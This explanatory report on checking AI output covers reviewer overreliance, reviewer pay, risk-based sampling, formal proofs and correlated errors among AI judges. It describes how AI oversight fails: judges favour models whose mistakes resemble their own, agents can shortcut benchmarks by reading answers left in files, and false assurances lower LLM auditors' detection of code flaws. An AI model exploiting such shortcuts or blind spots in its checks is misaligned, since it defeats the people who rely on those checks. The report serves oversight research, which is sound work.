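Some of those who did not check said they used AI only for things that did not matter, and some had stopped checking after finding the results reliable. Others thought that checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Because the question was open-ended, people may have left out methods and reasons that also applied to them. They may also have overstated how much they check, since most people consider checking responsible. An organisation that wants to know how its reviewers work will learn more from records like the one for the warehouse than from asking them.

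### Source documents, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids in a task much closer to professional verification. They used an AI system to extract five details, such as a study's location and main finding, from each of three articles about threatened animals, and to write plausible but false versions of those details. The 162 participants, members of the US public, each judged 15 answers, of which 30% on average were wrong.

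One group of 54 had the full article as a PDF. A second group of 54 had the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the AI answer. The remaining 54 had an explanation written by a language model. Irons and colleagues told this group that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it judged the answer correct or incorrect. In fact, their prompt asked the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes produced arguments against a wrong answer anyway.

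| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers that participants accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But people given explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were right, and Irons and colleagues found them significantly worse at spotting the wrong ones.

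The last two rows of the table follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. The share of all answers that were wrong but accepted is then half of (acceptance − accuracy + 30%). For the group with explanations, this is half of (86.5 − 80.8 + 30), or about 18%, so they accepted about 18 of every 30 wrong answers.

Overall accuracy hides the problem because these participants hardly ever rejected a right answer. The fewer answers are wrong, the more misleading accuracy becomes. If the estimated rates stayed the same when only 4% of answers were wrong, as in the running example's office, people with the full article would judge about 90% of answers correctly and people with explanations about 96%. The second group would look better despite missing far more errors, and someone who accepted every answer would also score 96%.

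The comparison also depends on speed. At the speeds in the table, a person would find about 17 errors an hour with either the full article or explanations, and about 26 with passages. If reviewers have more items than they can reach, they would therefore find as many errors per hour with explanations as with the full article. But they would also approve more wrong answers, and users may trust those more than answers that nobody has checked.

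Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups for simple details such as a location, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They also did somewhat better than those with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. A summary may depend on something outside the three paragraphs, and a search based on the words of the AI answer can easily miss what the answer left out.

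Irons and colleagues point out that professional data curators might behave differently from the public. Explanations that give the case for and against an answer might also mislead people less than explanations that recommend a verdict.

### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

In these experiments, 30% or about 50% of the AI answers were wrong, whereas 4% of the reports in the office contain a serious error. When errors are rarer, a reviewer may catch a smaller share of them.

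Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose 60% of faulty reports and 10% of sound ones contain something that looks odd. If half of all reports are faulty, 86% of the odd-looking ones contain an error. If 4% are faulty, only 20% of the odd-looking ones do, even though the reviewer is just as good at telling faulty reports from sound ones. After enough searches that find no error, it is natural to let the next odd detail pass.

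Psychologists report that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and that people watching displays tend to detect fewer signals as a long session goes on. Comparing a claim with its source depends less on noticing. A reviewer who compares the rent in a report with the rent in the lease will see any difference, even if differences are rare, though there is a danger that the reviewer will stop opening the lease.

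*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that people rely more on a system when they have seen it make fewer errors. Each of 577 participants saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, with a 50-cent reward for success. The average bid was 27 cents among those who had seen one error and 21 cents among those who had seen five. Using a better tool more is reasonable, and the study did not measure whether people also checked its output less carefully.

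It's also unclear how much reviewers tire over a day of similar decisions. Shaw and Nave's participants answered seven puzzles, and Irons and colleagues' task took 17 minutes on average, so neither experiment can show how people perform after reviewing dozens of reports.

### What it costs to pay for accuracy

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, found another reason why rare errors may escape. In their model, the pay needed to keep a person checking rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Knowledge at Wharton reports their name for this, the "human-AI contracting paradox". Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, restate the result and extend it. They assume that an employer cannot see how hard a reviewer works, only whether the finished output is correct. If the AI is wrong with probability p, and a check finds an error with probability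 q, then

chance that the finished output is correct = 1 − p × (1 − q)

Without a check, the chance is 1 − p. A check therefore adds only p × q, which shrinks as the AI improves.

Suppose a careful check finds 75% of errors, and a reviewer will do it only if it raises their expected pay by at least £30. If the employer offers a bonus for every report that turns out to be correct, the bonus must be at least £30 ÷ (p × 0.75) to make the check worthwhile, where p is the probability that the report is wrong before the check.

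| AI error rate | Correct without a check | Correct with a check | Bonus needed per correct report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 90% | £100 |
| 4% | 96% | 99% | £1,000 |
| 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.9% | £10,000 |

At an error rate of 4%, a reviewer who approves every report unread collects the bonus on 96 in 100. The employer has to pay an average of £990 per report to get £30 worth of effort. If each error did £5,000 of damage, a check would prevent £150 on average, five times what it costs the reviewer. The employer would still pay more in bonuses than it saved, and might reasonably let the errors through.

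Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy and reviewers are indifferent to risk, the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate payment rules may slow this growth. But as long as pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the required pay still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

The result does not rule out other ways of paying reviewers. The model excludes fines, which could create the same incentive at a lower average cost, though few people would take a job in which one missed error cost them £1,000. The employer could also pay for each error found. At an error rate of 4%, a bonus of £1,000 per error would be paid on three checks in 100, for an average of £30 a report. Someone would have to confirm that each supposed error was real, and the reviewer would earn no bonus for the other 97 checks. Yin and colleagues propose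 a bonus for catching errors that the employer has planted, so that how often it is paid no longer depends on how good the AI is.

This is a theoretical argument that assumes a reviewer who cares only about money and effort. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they checked because they were responsible for the result or did not want to look stupid, and neither motive depends on a bonus. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which money improved performance in traditional settings, but describes the role of incentives in work with AI as largely unexplored. Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that pay combined with feedback can help, but the error rate in that experiment was so high that the paradox would hardly apply.

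### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Links to exact passages have the strongest evidence. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people worked faster with passages than with the full article, with no significant loss of accuracy. The main drawback was that they rejected more correct answers, which someone then has to recheck. This was one experiment on short articles, so reviewers should still be able to open the full document, especially to verify a summary or look for omissions.

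Another remedy is to have reviewers reach their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept a machine's answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, summarise earlier studies as showing that such measures reduce overreliance without making reliance more appropriate. That can happen if people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Answering first also takes time, and for a long report it would mean redoing most of the work. For the warehouse, the reviewer could take a few minutes to note the required capacity and a plausible rent before opening the draft, although nobody has shown how much such a brief note helps.

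Evidence is mixed on whether marking uncertainty in AI output helps people judge it. Irons and colleagues cite research in which first-person hedges in an AI system's answers lowered users' trust and made them more accurate. Zhu and colleagues found that matching an answer's wording to the system's confidence did not help raters separate right answers from wrong ones, though the raters were language models standing in for people. A mark can help only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. A general warning that AI makes mistakes appears on everything, so a reviewer cannot use it to decide where to look. Respondents to a survey by Kelley and colleagues disliked such warnings and preferred advice to check the results, but the survey did not test whether either changed people's behavior.

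Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition-level maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI system's justification. With so few students, the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped. The students could already work through the problems themselves. Language models that had to judge immediately, without working anything out, improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with the justifications. An explanation can therefore help a checker who has little else to go on, but such a checker is also poorly placed to notice when the explanation is wrong.

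Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to write justifications that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the loss was mainly on wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through their training. For one of them, Tulu3.1-8B, raters read justifications for wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that they had at first accepted. They then rejected 71.7% of these answers when the justifications came from the model before it was trained on which responses people prefer, and 60.2% when they came from the model after that training. One plausible reason is that such training makes all answers, including wrong ones, read more smoothly.

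Rewriting the justifications in a different style did not help either, but adding information from outside the original answer did. For maths, Zhu and colleagues had a model solve the same problem several times and point out where the solutions disagreed. For factual questions, they added the results of an external fact-check. The raters in both cases were language models, so the benefit to people is still untested.

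An explanation is therefore useful when it points to something the reviewer can check, such as a page number, a step in a calculation or a conflicting source. If the Leeds report explained that the site "offers ample capacity for current needs", the reviewer would only have another unsupported claim. If it gave the number of pallet spaces and cited the page of the landlord's plan, the reviewer could check the claim in a minute.

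## Choosing which output a person should check

The office's five reviewers can give a one-hour check to 150 of the week's 1,000 reports. Which 150 they choose strongly affects how many of the 40 serious errors they catch. From here on, the example assumes that if a report contains a serious error, a one-hour check has a 60% chance of finding it.

### Four ways to spend 150 hours

The office could check every report lightly, check a random sample thoroughly, check the reports most likely to be wrong, or check those the AI system marks as uncertain.

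| Rule | Assumption | Faulty reports checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything for nine minutes | A light check finds 10% of errors | 40 | 4 |
| Check a random 15% for an hour | None beyond the 60% detection rate | 6 | 3.6 |
| Check the riskiest 15% for an hour | The ranking puts half the errors in the top 15% | 20 | 12 |
| Check the 15% that the AI is least sure of for an hour | One in ten of these is wrong | 15 | 9 |

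The assumptions are invented, so the table only shows what each rule would have to achieve.

Light checks work if errors show up quickly. Nine minutes is too short to read a report but long enough to trace three figures. If one of a report's 40 figures is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, tracing three finds it 7.5% of the time. The office would then catch three errors a week, fewer than with a random sample, and about 36 reviewed reports would still contain a serious error. Reviewers who know which figures the decision depends on should do better. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that reviewing everything equally keeps the appearance of equal scrutiny while each item gets less of it as volume grows.

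A half-hour check doubles the checked share to 30%, so it catches more errors than a one-hour check only if the detection rate falls by less than half. In a random sample, reviewers would catch 4.8 errors at a 40% detection rate and 2.4 at 20%. Reading takes 21 minutes in either check, which leaves 39 minutes for tracing figures in the one-hour check and nine in the half-hour check. Reviewers would have less than a quarter of the tracing time, so the detection rate could easily fall by more than half. With two-hour checks, reviewers would reach only 75 reports, with three faulty ones among them on average, so even perfect detection would catch fewer errors than the 3.6 expected from one-hour checks.

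### What a random sample proves

A random sample catches few errors, but reviewers can use it to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose they check 150 random reports and find no errors. If 2% of all reports were faulty, the chance of drawing 150 sound ones would be 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5%. The office can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this upper limit.

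This assumes that reviewers find every error in the reports they check. If they find only 60%, the bound rises to 2% ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3%. A week's output could then contain 33 faulty reports even though the reviewers found no errors in the sample. The 60% has to come from a test of the reviewers, because the sample doesn't show which errors they missed.

One week's sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If reviewers find four errors in 150 reports, the observed rate is 2.7%, which becomes 4.4% after correcting for missed errors. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. Combining several weeks narrows the range, provided that the AI system and the type of work stay the same. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the office would have to check about 3,000 reports and find no errors, which would take the whole team 20 weeks, even if reviewers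 caught every error.

The sample also has to be random. If reviewers take whatever arrives first on Monday, or skip the long reports, the result applies only to reports like the ones they chose.

### Ranking by risk, with a random part beside it

A risk ranking needs information that is available before the check and is associated with errors, such as a new client or an unusual number of figures. The office can look for such signs in its records of past checks. With ranking, 13% of the reports that reviewers check are faulty instead of 4%, and seeing errors more often may help them stay alert.

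The assumption that half the errors fall in the top 15% is plausible, but whether it holds depends on the task. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, a ranking learned from an earlier release put about 70% of the target cases in the top 15% in one comparison and 51% in another. Gains elsewhere were smaller. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) simulated using a limited number of human labels to correct AI answers to 100 questions. Sending more labels where they were most useful took 18% to 23% fewer labels than spreading them evenly to reach the same accuracy.

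Some programs flag items instead of ranking them, and false alarms can then fill the queue. Jarmak points out that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. Suppose a program flags 70% of the office's faulty reports and 10% of its sound ones. The reviewers would then have 28 faulty reports and 96 sound ones to check, and they can handle that total of 124. If the program flagged 20% of the sound ones, they would have 220 reports to check and would need another rule to choose among them.

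A ranking can also direct reviewers away from a whole type of error. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tested a method that selects which aspects of an item people should judge, based partly on how much their judgements vary. The method never selected ethics and societal impact at the budgets tested. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the human reviews in the data discussed that aspect, so there was almost no variation for the method to detect. The paper recommends full reviews of a random fraction of items alongside the targeted ones, because an AI system can make the same mistake in many items, and targeted reviews miss it if it is in a part they leave out.

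Suppose an update puts a wrong exchange rate into one in ten of the office's routine reports, all of which rank low. Reviewers who check only the top 150 will never see the error. They will still catch about 12 errors a week, so their records will look the same as before.

To guard against this, the office could spend 120 hours on the highest-ranked reports and 30 on reports drawn at random from the other 880. If errors are spread evenly through the top 150, reviewers would catch about 10 errors a week instead of 12. But they would have an 84% chance of finding at least one of the exchange-rate errors in the first week.

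The random part also lets the office estimate how many errors the ranking misses. If reviewers find five errors in 300 low-ranked reports over ten weeks, the observed rate is 1.7%. Allowing for errors the reviewers miss raises it to 2.8%, or about 24 faulty reports a week among the 880. To estimate the error rate for all reports, the office has to weight each group by its share of the total, as Jarmak advises. A simple average would give too much weight to reports that reviewers chose because they looked risky.

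### Sending people what the AI is unsure of

An AI system's confidence can guide reviewers if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be right are right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this approach on fact-checking. Members of the US public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with a bonus for accuracy. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model current in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true. It had no web access, though the participants did. Agarwal and colleagues then calibrated its probabilities.

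They call their method a sufficient-statistic approach because it reduces everything the designer needs to know about people's behaviour to one curve, V(x). This is the share of statements that people judge correctly when they learn that the AI puts the chance of truth at x. The AI's own answer is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer compares that probability with V(x) and assigns each statement to people or the AI, whichever is more accurate.

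In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each, which gave an estimate of the curve.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is correct | People who see the probability are correct | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

People did better than the AI only when its probability was between 33% and 69%. The curve of people's accuracy against that probability was roughly convex, bending upwards towards both ends. This implies that, for the statements they judge, people are on average at least as accurate when they see the exact probability as when they see a vaguer version.

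The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the stated probability, not on how the system words that probability or which other statements the system handles alone. This assumption let Agarwal and colleagues predict the results of rules that nobody had tried. They tested five rules in a second stage, with new participants and 80,000 judgements.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
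|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, with a rough version in three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so dividing the statements between AI and people added only 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements made no significant difference. But the best rule cut human time per statement by more than half compared with having people judge everything with the AI's help, which matters when reviewers have limited time.

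People did worse than the AI on its confident answers mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Shaw and Nave's participants made the opposite mistake, following a chatbot too readily. The studies differ in many ways. For example, Agarwal and colleagues gave everyone a calibrated probability and feedback after each statement. Professionals can also fail to benefit from AI advice. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes an earlier study of radiologists by Moehring and others. The radiologists performed about the same on average with an AI tool as without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them.

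In an August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which was 86.4% accurate on its own. The best rule would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and the gain over full automation would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. They ran no new experiment with people, so this result depends on the curve staying the same.

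The office could use the method but not these cut-offs. An accountant with the lease at hand will be right far more often than a member of the public judging an uncertain statement, so more reports would be worth sending to a person. The experiment also counted all mistakes as equally bad.

A well-calibrated AI can still make confident errors. In the table of four rules, the AI could correctly rate 150 reports as 90% likely to be sound and the other 850 as 97% likely. Those 850 would still contain about 25 of the 40 errors. Calibration can also drift, and the office would notice only if it kept checking some of the reports the AI was confident about.

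### Ranking by the cost and reversibility of a mistake

A report that is unlikely to be wrong may still be the most important one to check. A simple estimate of what an hour of review is worth is

value per hour = chance of an error × detection rate × harm the check would prevent ÷ hours per check

Reversibility affects the third term. If someone can easily correct a mistake later, an early check prevents only the harm done before then. The figures below are invented and use the 60% detection rate.

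| Report | Chance of an error | Harm that later correction can't undo | Hours per check | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background note | 10% | £200 | 1 | £12 |
| Online price list | 5% | £1,000 | 1 | £30 |
| Advice on a ten-year lease | 2% | £200,000 | 4 | £600 |

The lease advice ranks first by a wide margin, even though it is the least likely to be wrong and takes four times as long to check. The estimates can be rough because the harm varies a thousandfold in this example and the chance of an error only fivefold. The lease advice would still rank first if the estimate of its harm were ten times too high.

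*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes a similar ranking based on how likely an answer is to be wrong, whether a reviewer can fix the error, its impact and the cost of review. In a test on public data where reviewers could check 20% of the answers, this ranking almost tied with one based on risk alone on one measure. It did better on another measure, but that result depends on the paper's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

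Ranking by consequence fails if people exaggerate the stakes to get their own work checked. It can also underrate small errors that an AI system repeats. A mistake that costs £200 in one background note costs £100,000 if the system makes it in 500 of them, so the office should estimate the harm a mistake would do if repeated, as well as the harm it would do in a single report.

Jarmak recommends showing reviewers each item's consequence, reversibility and evidence separately, because a reviewer given a single unexplained score must either repeat the work behind it or trust it. Each item also needs a named person with the power to reject it, and the check has to happen before the step that can't be undone, which for the lease is signing.

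### Limiting review without judging content

Most of these rules require someone or something to assess each item before deciding whether a person should check it. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) argues that this creates a dilemma in fields where errors can do severe or irreversible harm. If an AI system makes the assessment, its mistakes affect what people see, but if people make it, they use up the time the rule was supposed to save. Naito therefore proposes using rules that only count things to limit what reaches reviewers.

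The argument applies where three other conditions also hold: no mechanical test can establish that an item is correct, a person or organisation is accountable for errors, and anyone can submit. Naito's examples are patent examination, court filings and peer review. The argument does not apply to the office, because the office can order fewer reports.

In Naito's model, the review load (the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs) grows by a percentage each year, while hiring adds a fixed amount of capacity. The load therefore eventually exceeds capacity, no matter how many reviewers there are at the start. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years. Slowing the load's growth has a more lasting effect than adding reviewers.

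The design has three parts.

- *A score.* A program counts features such as pages, claims and references, divides each count by the usual number in the field, treats results below 1 as 1, and multiplies them together. With equal weights, an application with twice the usual number of all three scores 8.
- *A cap.* Reviewers spend a fixed number of hours on review, such as 100 a week in total, and unfinished work waits. This protects the depth of each review, but the queue can still grow.
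- *A costly route for the excess.* Submitters who exceed the score threshold or their personal allowance must spend their own time on each extra submission, after proving their identity. Naito rules out fees because one high enough to deter a rich submitter would exclude many others.

To illustrate the third part, Naito describes people waiting in an office for two hours or more per submission. Naito uses the example to show that such a route is possible but does not recommend it as it stands.

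Naito ran a simulation to compare hiring and training alone with the full design, which includes a limit on each person's submissions. The simulation drew 100,000 random sets of assumptions and recorded the first year the load exceeded capacity. With the main assumptions, the median was year 5 for hiring and training alone and year 8 for the full design.

| Assumptions | Full design lasts longer | Hiring and training last longer | Median gain |
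|---|---|---|---|
| Main ranges | 91.2% | 1.8% | 3 years |
| The score halves the load at first but has no effect after five years | 19.9% | 31.4% | None |
| Submissions grow by 0–5% a year | 48.6% | 33.4% | None |
| Submissions grow by 50–100% a year | 100% | 0% | 5 years |
| Review time per item does not grow | 94.5% | 0% | At least 16 years |

The remaining cases are ties. Nobody has used the design, so Naito had to assume how strongly the score would reduce the load and for how long. If submitters learn to get around the score within about six years, the full design lasts longer in fewer than half the cases. AI tools can already shorten or restructure a document on request, so this may happen much sooner. Limits on submissions per person are more robust than the score. Even with the full design, more than 90% of demand exceeds capacity by year 20 in the median case.

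Naito answers seven objections, some more convincingly than others. To the objection that better AI will make review easier, Naito replies that if submissions triple while the error rate halves, the number of errors still rises by half. This is correct, but it depends on volume growing faster than accuracy improves. Naito makes a similar point against accepting superficial review once AI makes fewer errors than people. Naito also argues that hiring cannot keep up with growth by a fixed percentage, although real growth may slow. Requiring people to disclose their use of AI does not help if nobody can verify what they disclose.

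Naito's objection to having AI verify AI is weaker. Naito argues that someone must verify the verifying system, or people will approve work that nobody has reviewed. But people can test that system on a random sample without rechecking everything it has passed.

The remaining objections concern fairness. Naito argues that a right to submit does not include a right to immediate processing, and would record the legal filing date immediately. Well-funded submitters could pay others to wait, which Naito accepts because they would be paying for the review time they use. Waiting would deter few valuable submissions. If a submission is worth $10,000, waiting time costs $30 an hour and the score doubles the wait, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter it. Waiting would be harder for people who have disabilities or live far from an office, and Naito's proposed exemptions would reduce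 that burden but not remove it.

The score measures how much work a submission creates, which is a poor guide to whether the submission is wrong. A short application based on invented evidence would go straight into the queue, while a long and careful one might have to wait. Reviewers would still have to find the invented evidence themselves, though they should have more time to look.

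## Using machines to check machines

In the running example, reviewers can fully check 150 of the week's 1,000 reports. A program can check all 1,000 without getting tired. How much this helps depends on what passing the check shows about a report, which differs widely between a program that adds up columns and a language model that reads the text and gives an opinion.

### What a pass establishes

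| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format and arithmetic | The required parts are there and the sums add up | Any figure that the sums start from |
| Software test | The program gives the expected result in the cases tried | Cases nobody tried, and the expected result itself |
| Match against a source | The text and the source give the same figure | The source, or the choice of figure |
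| Formal proof | The stated theorem follows from the stated definitions and assumptions | Whether the theorem says what its author meant |
| A second AI model's judgement | Another model raised no objection | Anything, especially errors that both models make |

An AI judge can comment on anything, including whether an argument makes sense, but its approval guarantees nothing. Each of the other checks here guarantees something definite but narrow.

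In the report on the Leeds warehouse, an arithmetic check would confirm that £410,000 is 12% less than £466,000, and a source match would find £410,000 in the draft lease. The report would pass both checks even though it leaves out £300,000 of racking.

A software test compares a program's output with an answer worked out beforehand. If that answer is wrong, a faulty program can pass. For example, a test that uses last year's tax rate will pass a program that charges tax at last year's rate.

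Such faults can stay hidden for a long time. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an AI agent has to get a scientific paper's code running and report the results. They found 15 errors in the tasks, including wrong reference answers and tasks that no agent could solve. They also found that 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file left over from an earlier run. Weaker agents rarely got far enough to expose these faults, so the faults became apparent only when the best agents were close to full marks.

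### A correct proof of the wrong statement

In a formal proof, the author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a language precise enough for a program to check. This is the strongest machine check available, because a proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a mistake in its reasoning. The theorem as written may still not match what the author meant to prove.

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts invoices by date, and asks for a proof that the output is always in date order. A program that deletes every invoice and returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the proof would be correct. The company should also have required the output to contain the same invoices as the input. Mathematicians face a similar risk when a definition is slightly wrong, or when a theorem has conditions that nothing can satisfy, so that it is true but applies to nothing.

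Formal proof still saves a great deal of review, because a person needs to read only the statement and the definitions behind it. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them have proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. A specialist who needed a week for each manuscript would take nearly 14 years to read them all. For the results with Lean proofs, mathematicians can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, and whether the result is new and worth having. For the other results, someone needs to follow the argument itself. OpenAI has warned that these could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

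Most office work has no precise statement to prove. Nobody can write a theorem that a warehouse is a good choice, for example, so organisations ask a second AI model to judge the work.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faulty reports, and a faulty report escapes only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, a faulty report has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of escaping. The chance is higher if the checkers tend to miss the same reports.

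Let p be the share that each checker misses, and ρ (rho) the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. For two yes-or-no outcomes with the same probability p, the covariance is ρ times the variance, p(1 − p). Adding this to the independent case gives

chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%.

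If both checkers read all the office's reports, 40 of which are faulty, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Both checkers miss | Faulty reports that escape | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1.6 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 2.9 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.8 | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 8 | None |

If two checkers each catch 80% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches only 40% of the errors that the first misses, so together they miss 12% of all errors. A less accurate second checker can work better if its misses are independent of the first's. If it missed 40% of errors, the pair would miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%.

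A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 10% of the 960 sound reports, and does so independently, together they flag 19%, or about 182 reports. The reviewers could not spend an hour checking each one.

### How far AI judges make the same mistakes

The value of an AI judge therefore depends on a correlation that researchers have to measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. This figure leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, so it is not the ρ in the formula. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

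An AI judge is likely to approve a mistake that it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. When the two models took the same questions in multiple-choice form, the Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

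Two later studies directly measured ρ, the average correlation between pairs of judges. Both used it to calculate a panel's effective number of independent votes, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges. As judges are added, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. It measures how much information the panel provides, but does not predict how often the majority will be right.

| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
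|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two different prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge matched it on 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

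Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested the other two groups on a task with two possible answers, choosing the better of two AI responses. The three leading models were right 91–93% of the time, far more often than the small models, but their errors overlapped much more. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives a similar ratio. With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, both judges in a pair err on about 4.8% of items, compared with 0.64% if they were independent.

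Faulty reference answers could explain part of this overlap. If the answer key is wrong, three good judges will all give the right answer and all be marked wrong. Judges that err on 8% of 400 items make about 32 errors each, so a dozen faulty reference answers would matter a lot. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the key barely changed the correlation among the small models. But those models were already wrong on more than a third of items, so this is only weak evidence that faulty answers would have little effect on the correlation among accurate models.

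The errors of leading models and small ones were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models in the table still did better on their own, at 93.3%, so independence is useful only if the extra checkers are accurate enough.

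The correlations in these studies cover all wrong judgements, including rejections of good work, so they are only a rough guide to how often two checkers would miss the same error. They still support part of Catalini and colleagues' objection to using AI to check AI. A second AI judge usually helps, but much less than its accuracy alone would suggest, and unanimity among judges is weaker evidence than it seems. The office would probably gain more from a program that matches figures against the original documents. Such a program also makes mistakes, such as missing a figure written out in words, but it is unlikely to make the same ones as a language model.

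### Checkers that accept reassurance

Checkers also repeat each other's mistakes when one reads the other's conclusions. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this with language models that audited code for security flaws. They gave each model notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, and others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing one was missing. The study covered 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions and 11 model configurations.

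False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it. This is probably because a model searches the code and finds the check when told it is missing, but has no reason to search when told that everything is in order. The effect resembles automation bias in people. True notes raised accuracy by only two points, which was not statistically significant.

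Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to work at first, but failed when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new code. A better remedy was to verify each note against the code in a separate step, then show the auditor which notes were false. For one model, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes were false and did not lower it when they were true. For another, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The models saw each function in isolation, so the results may differ for an agent that can explore a whole program.

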